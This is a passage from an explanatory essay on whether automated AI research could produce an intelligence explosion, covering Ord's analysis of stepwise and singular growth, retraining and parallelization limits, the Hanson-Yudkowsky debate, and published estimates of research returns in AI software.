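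### Improvement in steps

AI research proceeds in steps, because a new system can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short to hear. In AI research, each step can take months.

Suppose each cycle takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date. The continuous version of the rule, dA/dt = A², diverges at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only doubled. A larger gain per cycle would not make the stepwise version diverge, because only a finite number of one-year cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

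Growth in steps can therefore diverge only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord states the exact condition as a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, growth is singular exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has no upper limit.

If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, developers complete only finitely many cycles before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the cumulative gains have an upper limit, so does A. If the cycle lengths have a finite sum and the cumulative gains have no upper limit, A passes any given level after finitely many cycles, and all the cycles end by a fixed date.

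If cycles shrink too slowly, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each cycle. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from one, A has 620 digits after four cycles, or about two years, but it stays finite at every later date. In another, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time, but that happens around year 100, and after 13 years A has risen by only about 14. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore doesn't help much in predicting how fast it will be over any period people care about.

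### Solomonoff's machines

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) described an early version of this feedback. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that it would halve every two years once AI computer scientists matched the human ones in total capacity, and that the same money would then buy more AI scientists. If the first such AI workforce cost $100 million and people went on spending $10 million a year, its capacity would reach infinity in about 11 years according to his equations.

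In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The whole infinite series is over in four years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec asked how much of this speed-up is necessary for growth to diverge. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, as the gains from a better algorithm and a better circuit multiply. He thought this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But growth still diverged when he assumed only that speed rises with the square of knowledge. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

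The table shows these cases as cycles, the first of which takes two years, and gives the total years needed. The last column adds a minimum cycle length to Solomonoff's sequence.

| Cycles | Each takes half as long as the last | nth is n² times as fast as the first | nth is n times as fast as the first | Each takes half as long, but at least 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.85 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
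| 10 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 5.86 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.19 | 7.20 | 7.75 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 3.27 | 10.4 | 27.8 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 3.29 | no finite total | no finite total |

When the nth cycle is n times as fast as the first, cycle lengths shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. A finite total requires a slightly greater speed-up, by the same kind of nested logarithms that Moravec found in the smooth case.

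The three-month minimum makes no difference for the first 3.75 years. In the next three months, Solomonoff's sequence goes through infinitely many cycles, while the sequence with the minimum completes one.

The doubling time can fall even if the length of each cycle stays the same. Suppose a developer releases one system a year, and successive systems are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times better than the one before. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. This growth is faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time because each cycle still takes a year.

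### Does retraining get in the way?

If developers have to train every generation from scratch, which can take three months or more, that step could stop cycles from shrinking. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not block it.

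The argument is that developers can use better software to shorten training. When training efficiency doubles, they normally make a more capable model, but they could instead train an equally capable one with half the compute, in about half the time. Davidson's central estimate was that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so making the whole cycle twice as fast takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining. In an extreme case where one doubling was enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number to two, so the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios.

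Davidson also built spreadsheet models in which half the compute goes to research and half to continual retraining. They start when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. If software has to double three times for the pace of research to double, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the initial training run lasted 100 days and 10 months if it lasted 30. These delays are longer than the 20% in the simpler argument because the spreadsheets begin with long training runs, whereas that argument assumes developers have already been shortening them. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take 100 days when it begins.

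Neither calculation shows that growth could diverge in practice, because both let training time shrink without limit. In the spreadsheets, AI researchers also benefit from retraining continuously, without waiting for a run to finish. Davidson acknowledges that real software would hit some limit before infinity, and that retraining could cause much longer delays if developers can't divide the work among enough chips. But the models leave out improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as running a finished model more cheaply or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues think these might avoid retraining delays but are unsure how far they can go.

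### Why a minimum is likely

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could make every important cycle arbitrarily short. Some cycles already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions and tools. But repeating that without changing the underlying model would probably soon stop helping. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

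More researchers and chips don't necessarily shorten each cycle. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that some calculations in training runs and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes new technology, such as faster chips. His example is a robot factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many of today's engineers work on it.

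Standard models allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can use at once. Better technology raises the limit, for example by helping AI agents divide up a project and combine their results. If the limit rises as fast as the research workforce, the standard prediction still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

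Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

Even a firm minimum cycle length would leave room for enormous growth. If each cycle doubles efficiency, a three-month minimum allows a 16-fold improvement per year, a one-month minimum allows a 4,096-fold improvement, and a one-week minimum allows an improvement of more than 10^15-fold. A mandatory test before each new system could lengthen the minimum, but purely technical limits may leave it very short.

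### Four phases and several ceilings

Ord expects an explosion to have several phases if each cycle multiplies A by about the same amount. At first, people do all the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling. A singular equation might therefore fit the accelerating phase very well but fail badly in the later phases.

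Growth also depends on the gain per cycle. If each cycle adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth becomes linear once cycles reach their minimum length.

The ceiling could come from any of the following:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Resources are finite. Our solar system has one star, and spreading beyond it would be slow.
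- The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may likewise fall well short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words.
- The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that its successors can't overcome, or each new system may be larger and more complex until further improvement becomes too hard.

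So an intelligence explosion would not necessarily end in a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. Two explosions that started from different kinds of AI might end at different levels of intelligence.

Early growth could provide very little evidence of how high the ceiling is. In the simplest equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/A_max, where A_max is the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth is only 0.1% slower by the time A has risen a thousandfold, and 10% slower after a 100,000-fold rise.

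### Which measure goes to infinity?

Chalmers conceded that progress can look explosive on one measure of intelligence and modest on its logarithm. For example, if A grows according to the A × log A equation, log A grows only exponentially. Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, so researchers can ask whether growth diverges without first choosing between the two.

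The choice of measure matters if one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't. Engineers often measure the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI system makes a serious mistake every 100 hours on average, and mistakes happen at random, it completes about 99% of one-hour tasks without one. If the average rises to 10,000 hours, it completes about 99.99%. If the time between failures became infinite, the success rate would only reach 100%, which is not physically absurd.

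Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the kind tested at any length, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas. The horizon also doesn't measure how fast an AI works, so a rise in it need not shorten the cycle of AI research.

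The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time horizons differ greatly in other domains. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. One model could handle software tasks that take people hours, but its horizon for physically making coffee was about two minutes.

The note accepts that there is "a good argument" for an AI with fully general abilities having an infinite horizon. The horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, but nobody knows how sharply its growth would accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about this acceleration could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

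The evidence so far does not settle the question. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a hyperbola, the simplest curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues note that the doubling time has since shortened, from about seven months to about three months for models released since 2024. But the doubling time would shorten under any faster-than-exponential growth, whether or not it reaches infinity in finite time. As of May 2026, METR also considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, because the test had too few long tasks.

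Algorithmic efficiency could be a flawed measure for the same reason. Unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but Ord doubts it would make current AI designs good at tasks whose results a computer can't check.

### What a few years of data can show

Suppose an AI company found that a measure of capability, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In a power-law model, this would be a sign of singular growth, in which A reaches infinity in finite time. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A would then increase about 1,300-fold in the first year but still be finite at any later date.

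It is just as easy to mistake growth that reaches infinity in finite time for exponential growth. In one of Moravec's equations, A improves at a speed proportional to A^1.01. Starting from one, with time in years, A reaches about 38,000 after ten years, compared with 22,000 for the corresponding exponential. A small error in the estimated growth rate could hide that difference, yet A reaches infinity in year 100, which the exponential never does. By year 50, A would already have grown 10^30-fold, so a real system would probably have run into some other limit long before year 100.

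Noisy data is only part of the problem, because whether growth diverges depends on f(A) at every level of A, including levels that no AI has reached. Returns could be strong today and weaken later, or be weak today and later become strong enough to compensate. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the equation.

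Ord still treats an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, and one below one as some evidence against. Cunningham and colleagues use the elasticity to test whether progress is accelerating now, and it remains a direct test of that. To say more about the future, researchers would need to know how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on automatically marked tasks.

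### Danger without infinity

Modellers can reply that they never claimed their equations would hold to infinity. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that such infinities usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely over 11 years, and that alone would be drastic. He suggested that a scientific community 100 times as large might produce a century's worth of inventions, from the car to the large digital computer, in one year.

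Chan and colleagues also accept that their equations fail in the limit and that r must eventually fall below one. Ord does not object to using a model over a limited range. If A can rise by many orders of magnitude before levelling off, an equation with a singularity could describe and explain most of the rise, even though its prediction for the end of the rise is wrong.

The reply works only if the equation holds over the range that the forecast needs. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and the same equation reaches infinity about two months later. From the third doubling of efficiency onwards, each takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If AI researchers could benefit from new methods only after another three-month training run, the projection would fail well before the pace had risen tenfold. The projection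 therefore depends on much shorter training runs, or on large gains from improving models that developers have already trained.

A tenfold speed-up doesn't require cycles that keep shrinking. If a developer cut its generation time from ten months to one, never shortened it again, and gained as much from each cycle as before, growth would not keep accelerating or reach infinity in a finite time. But progress would be ten times as fast, which Ord warns could still be dangerous.

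## What do evolution, chess and economic history show about the returns?

Until recently, AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure the returns directly, so writers looked at other cases in which more hardware, better algorithms or more people had produced better thinking. In 2013, Yudkowsky listed about a dozen such observations, only some of which showed steeply diminishing returns. He concluded that no single law covers them all, because they are evidence about different kinds of investment.

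### Chess programs

Each doubling of a chess program's computing power lets it search slightly further ahead, by about the same depth each time. This adds about the same number of points to the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, so exponentially more compute brings only linear gains in rating. This seems to support the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI's investment in itself soon produces almost no further improvement.

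But an Elo rating is itself a logarithm. Ord explains that the underlying measure is a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table uses an invented figure of 60 points gained per doubling of compute.

| Compute | Rating | Odds of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1 to 1 |
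| 2 | 2,560 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 2,620 | 2 to 1 |
| 16 | 2,740 | 4 to 1 |
| 1,024 | 3,100 | 32 to 1 |

A chess program's rating rises with the logarithm of compute, while its odds of winning rise with the square root of compute. Ord notes that steady progress in chess can likewise be called linear or exponential, depending on which measure is used. Neither measure shows whether self-improvement would fizzle out. That depends on how much a stronger system helps to build the next one, and playing chess well doesn't help a system write chess programs.

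Better software has also raised ratings. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary desktop processor. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second, while Deep Rybka had a rating of 3,202 and performed 2.4 billion. On those ratings, Deep Rybka would be favoured about 18 to one over Deep Blue, with a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that algorithms bring higher returns than hardware, especially since chess enthusiasts put far less work into their programs than Intel put into its chips.

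The odds are rough because the two machines were rated against different opponents. A bigger problem is that human programmers made all these improvements. The comparison shows that people could find much better algorithms, but not that a better program would have found the next improvement sooner.

### Five million years of brain evolution

Natural selection has improved minds too. Yudkowsky estimated that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he argued, the second step should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the first. Natural selection got steady returns even though it worked in much the same way throughout, so an AI that became a better designer with each improvement should speed up.

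One objection is that the choice of three species from the fossil record is arbitrary, and they may not be equal steps apart in intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that brain size grew at a roughly constant or slightly rising rate over the whole period. He also argued that if returns had diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with our ancestors. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest.

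Another objection is that years are a poor measure of evolutionary effort. Once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting one another, selection for intelligence may have become far stronger, so the later period could have needed much more selection for the same gain. Yudkowsky's answer uses two formulas from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of s in a population of N, then:

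chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s

A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, which takes 768 generations. Reducing the advantage to 0.3% lowers the chance to 0.6% and raises the time to almost 7,700 generations. So if successive improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

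But the formulas are about offspring, not intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could lead to many more offspring. Brains would then have kept evolving quickly even if each mutation added less intelligence than the one before. Evolutionary evidence makes very steeply diminishing returns less likely, but it is too indirect to give a value for r.

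The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect, because observers exist only where intelligence has evolved. Yudkowsky drew on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom and illustrated it with lockpickers. Suppose many people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes ten hours or more. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, on average, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. By the same logic, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took too little time to be one of them, so any hidden difficulty probably came much earlier. Engineers might not find it difficult anyway, just as people easily make freely rotating wheels, which evolution has hardly ever produced.

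### Brains four times as large

Most of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees is probably in how the brain works, rather than its size. Human brains are about four times as large, and humans have landed on the Moon, but Yudkowsky rejected the inference that extra hardware brings enormous returns. Organs can change size quickly under selection, so if a larger brain had been enough, human intelligence would have evolved much sooner.

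Yudkowsky drew a more limited conclusion from the growth of the human brain itself, which he took as evidence that better wiring had made additional brain tissue more valuable. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy, but brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which people may spend more on lighting in total when it becomes more efficient. Better AI designs may likewise make additional hardware more valuable, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute.

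None of this shows how intelligence would scale with brain size if the brain's design stayed the same. Among people, the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could affect both.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence. Humans are far more numerous, and they can talk and write, so their knowledge accumulates. If a species crosses the threshold to accumulating knowledge only once, a machine with a better brain than ours would not gain a comparable advantage over us. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have only just crossed it, because they cannot copy a skill directly between brains as AI systems could. But going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, and he acknowledged that growth records can hardly settle this. That leaves a serious gap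 in his case, because the contrast with chimpanzees is his most striking example of small changes in a brain producing very large gains.

### Faster minds or more minds?

An AI with spare computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds or larger ones, or to search for a better design. Yudkowsky expected more minds to bring the lowest returns and better-designed minds the highest. He criticised Hanson's economic models, in which computers run copies of human minds, for including only the increase in the number of minds. Hanson replied that he did not consider the other effects negligible, and that a model usually has to leave out something important.

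Yudkowsky calculated that a mind could physically run a million times faster than ours, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Faster thinking helps less where research has to wait for equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to queue for telescopes. He argued that most fields are not like this, since most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. Observatories and particle accelerators are booked for every minute. AI research may be closer to astronomy, because companies have a strong incentive to keep expensive chips running around the clock.

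As evidence about the returns on adding more people, Yudkowsky used a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played individually, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky thought this showed how inefficiently people combine their thinking. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and admitted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

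He saw a similar pattern in science. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Perhaps discoveries are getting harder, or have to come one after another, in which case AI researchers would face the same problem. Or perhaps scientific institutions waste much of the extra effort, in which case AI might do better.

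In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson's co-author on the paper imagined a company that could copy a talented researcher called Ava instead of hiring more people. New hires would tend to be worse than Ava because the pool of talent is limited, but every copy would be as good as her. A critic agreed about the first few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

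### Eighteen times as many researchers

Economists have measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined various industries, products and firms, and found that ideas were getting harder to find in every case. The 18-fold rise in the effort behind each doubling of chip density, which Jones used to illustrate β, fits this pattern. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the chip industry has been falling by about 6.8% a year, which would halve it every decade.

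Thorstad adds examples from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Whether chip progress has become harder also depends on how it is measured. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to be surprised that later doublings take more researchers, or to treat exponential growth as normal.

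The pace of recursive self-improvement depends on how many researchers each doubling requires and how many it could supply. If density doubled every two years while research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last. If those researchers had been AI systems, and a chip twice as dense could run twice as many of them, each doubling would have supplied 100% more researchers. The chip data do show diminishing returns, as Thorstad argues, but the returns were still high enough that progress would have accelerated if researchers had run on chips. Yudkowsky similarly argued that Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but the performance of its chips grew faster.

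That comparison leaves out the factories that make denser chips and the physical limits on density. Chips are also a favourable case, since Jones's estimate of β for the US economy as a whole implies an r of only about a third.

### Hanson's growth transitions

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how to use evidence of this kind, an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson recommended the "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. Psychologists have found that this works well for everyday projects. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each trip to the shops.

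Hanson took as similar cases the rare occasions when growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing and size, he estimated that another transition would be substantially overdue within a century. It would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. In 1998 he had predicted a doubling time of a month to a year.

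Hanson did not expect one small group to bring this about. He imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to develop tools for making better tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better software did not improve the brains of the people who wrote it, and the team's output did not feed back quickly enough into its own abilities.

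### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's main reply came from economics. In the 1970s, many economists believed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. When the Federal Reserve tried this, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the old relationship broke down. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such patterns are unreliable for predicting the effects of a new policy, because the policy can change the behaviour that produced them, so economists have to model the underlying causes.

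Yudkowsky argued that people with much the same brains made all the technological progress in the historical record, so past patterns of growth may not hold once researchers can improve their own minds. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed computing power continuing on the same trend after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He argued that it would be strange if engineers who thought a million times faster still needed 18 months to double the speed of computers.

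Hanson answered that it is far too easy to invent new theories, and that people should test them where data are plentiful before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own made only vague predictions. But he pointed out that people who take the outside view can't agree on which past cases are similar. For comparison, Kurzweil chose the past growth of computing power, and another writer chose prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. Four transitions over 600 million years, including the origin of animal brains, are too few to support an estimate of doubling time as precise as a week to a month.

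The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from past returns, but it does not show that future returns will be higher. Yudkowsky expected them to be higher because better minds should make discoveries faster. However, most historical data come from periods when researchers were scarce, so they cannot show whether a shortage of experimental compute would limit progress if AI labour became plentiful. If it did, returns would be lower than those data suggest.

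### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require very fast growth over a long period, and he argues that such an unusual claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but demographers have since projected that it will level off at about 11 billion.

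Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's suggestion that AI systems have been doubling in intelligence every 18 months. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he argues that intelligence has grown less than proportionately with hardware, so further gains must be getting harder. He reasonably asks what "intelligence" could mean if it has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. But his own claim also requires a scale for measuring intelligence, and the chess example shows that the same progress can look slow on one scale and fast on another.

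Thorstad claims only that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have not met the burden of proof, not that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. In reply, *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argues that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying. It also defends the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a new growth model. The population example is compatible with a limited acceleration, since the number of people more than doubled in 75 years before growth slowed. But it is evidence against extrapolating a few years of rapid progress over many orders of magnitude.

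### Curves that history could refute

Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from choosing whichever historical case suited them. He proposed that each side write its position as curves relating investment to results, precise enough for anyone to calculate what follows, and state which historical facts would refute them. For example, someone who claims that every substantial gain in intelligence requires a hundred times as much hardware would have to explain how humans evolved from *Australopithecus* with a roughly fourfold increase in brain size.

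Researchers could then put the rival curves into a common format and list what each predicts and which facts count against it. The most ambitious stage would start with a wide range of possible curves, give more weight to simple and regular ones, and adjust the weights by how well each curve fits history. Yudkowsky expected even this to answer only a few yes-or-no questions. He noted that macroeconomists have had formal models for decades and still disagree about basic policy.

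He hoped that economists would take up the problem, and they have done much of the early work. Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion can now state that view as a claim about r and σ, and a sceptic can say which value is wrong and what data would show it. Davidson and Houlden's simulation comes closest to the final stage because it turns ranges of values into probabilities, but it uses one family of equations instead of testing many kinds of curve against history.

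Ord's work shows why the choice of curve matters, since curves that agree over the observed range can diverge completely beyond it. Yudkowsky's plan deals with this by favouring simple curves, an assumption a sceptic could reject. Evidence from evolution is especially hard to include because nobody has a measure of intelligence, or of selection for it, that could go into the same equation as researchers and chips.

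## How large are the returns in AI research today?

In the standard model, fully automated software research accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above one. Researchers have estimated r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. Their central estimates run from 0.83 to 1.89, and most of the uncertainty ranges include one.

### A ratio of growth rates

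Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but it is possible to estimate r without knowing either. In Jones's equation, with R for research effort, the growth rate of efficiency is:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If R grows by 1%, g_A rises by about λ%. If A grows by 1%, g_A falls by about β%. When both are growing, the percentage change in g_A per year is therefore:

change in g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If progress is steady, g_A is not changing, so the two terms on the right are equal. Rearranging them gives:

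r = λ ÷ β = g_A ÷ g_R

For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every nine, r is 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33.

Economists usually express these growth rates in log points, by taking the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Tripling every year is ln 3, or 1.10 log points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r equals one.

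The method gives only the ratio of λ to β, so it can't show how quickly progress would accelerate.

### Published estimates

The lowest estimate comes from a study of the chess program Stockfish by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), *Estimating Idea Production*. They converted each gain in Stockfish's Elo rating into the increase in computer speed that would have produced the same gain, counting about 99 points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network on which Stockfish's developers try out changes. They then fitted Jones's equation to the two series directly, without assuming steady progress. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

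Davidson and Houlden based their value on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for vision, language models and a third field. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared the doubling times of software efficiency with the growth of research inputs, and gave a range. The table shows these figures, which Tadepalli collected, and Tadepalli's own estimate in the last row.

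| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

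Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, Tadepalli's is a 95% interval, and Davidson and Houlden chose theirs as an input to a simulation. For chess, Tadepalli calculated the range from a standard error of 0.15. Only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies entirely above one. Their interval for the third field runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

The chess estimate is probably the least relevant to a software intelligence explosion. Fishtest's tests are more like experiments than researchers, so the estimate doesn't show what extra researchers could achieve with a fixed number of tests.

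### Counting research effort

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields who also contributed, while a broad one includes people who did not contribute. The error is harmless only if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at the same rate as the rest.

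Other researchers count employees. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 0.86 log points, but these totals include people who do no research. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing the same efficiency growth, 0.92 log points, by this lower figure would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4. There is a case for using the sector-wide figure, because companies learn from one another's work and the efficiency data cover models from many developers.

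Including experimental compute has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting each input's growth by its share of research spending. A company that spends its money efficiently gets the same extra progress from the last dollar it spends on each input, and an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. Suppose two-thirds of spending goes on compute, which grows 3.7-fold a year, and one-third on staff. Research effort then grows by:

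0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points

This lowers r to 0.92 ÷ 1.15 = 0.80.

Even 0.80 may overstate the return that matters for a software intelligence explosion, because it is the return when labour and compute grow together. If σ is one, labour has a weight of one-third, so the return on labour alone is only about 0.27. If σ is above one, plentiful AI labour could eventually replace compute, and 0.80 would then be the right figure to compare with one.

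### Measuring efficiency

Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. Tadepalli combines four, and the last column of the table shows the value of r that each would give on its own, with research effort growing by 0.86 log points a year.

| What became more efficient | Log points per year | Weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
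| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only innovations that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

The first row gets the most weight because inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. But the estimate covers only a short period and a small set of models. It is also indirect, because Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) inferred it from prices after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

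Without such adjustments, prices are misleading. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of the fall comes from better chips, and part comes from developers spending extra compute on training to make the finished model cheaper to run. They could do this much less freely with a fixed stock of chips.

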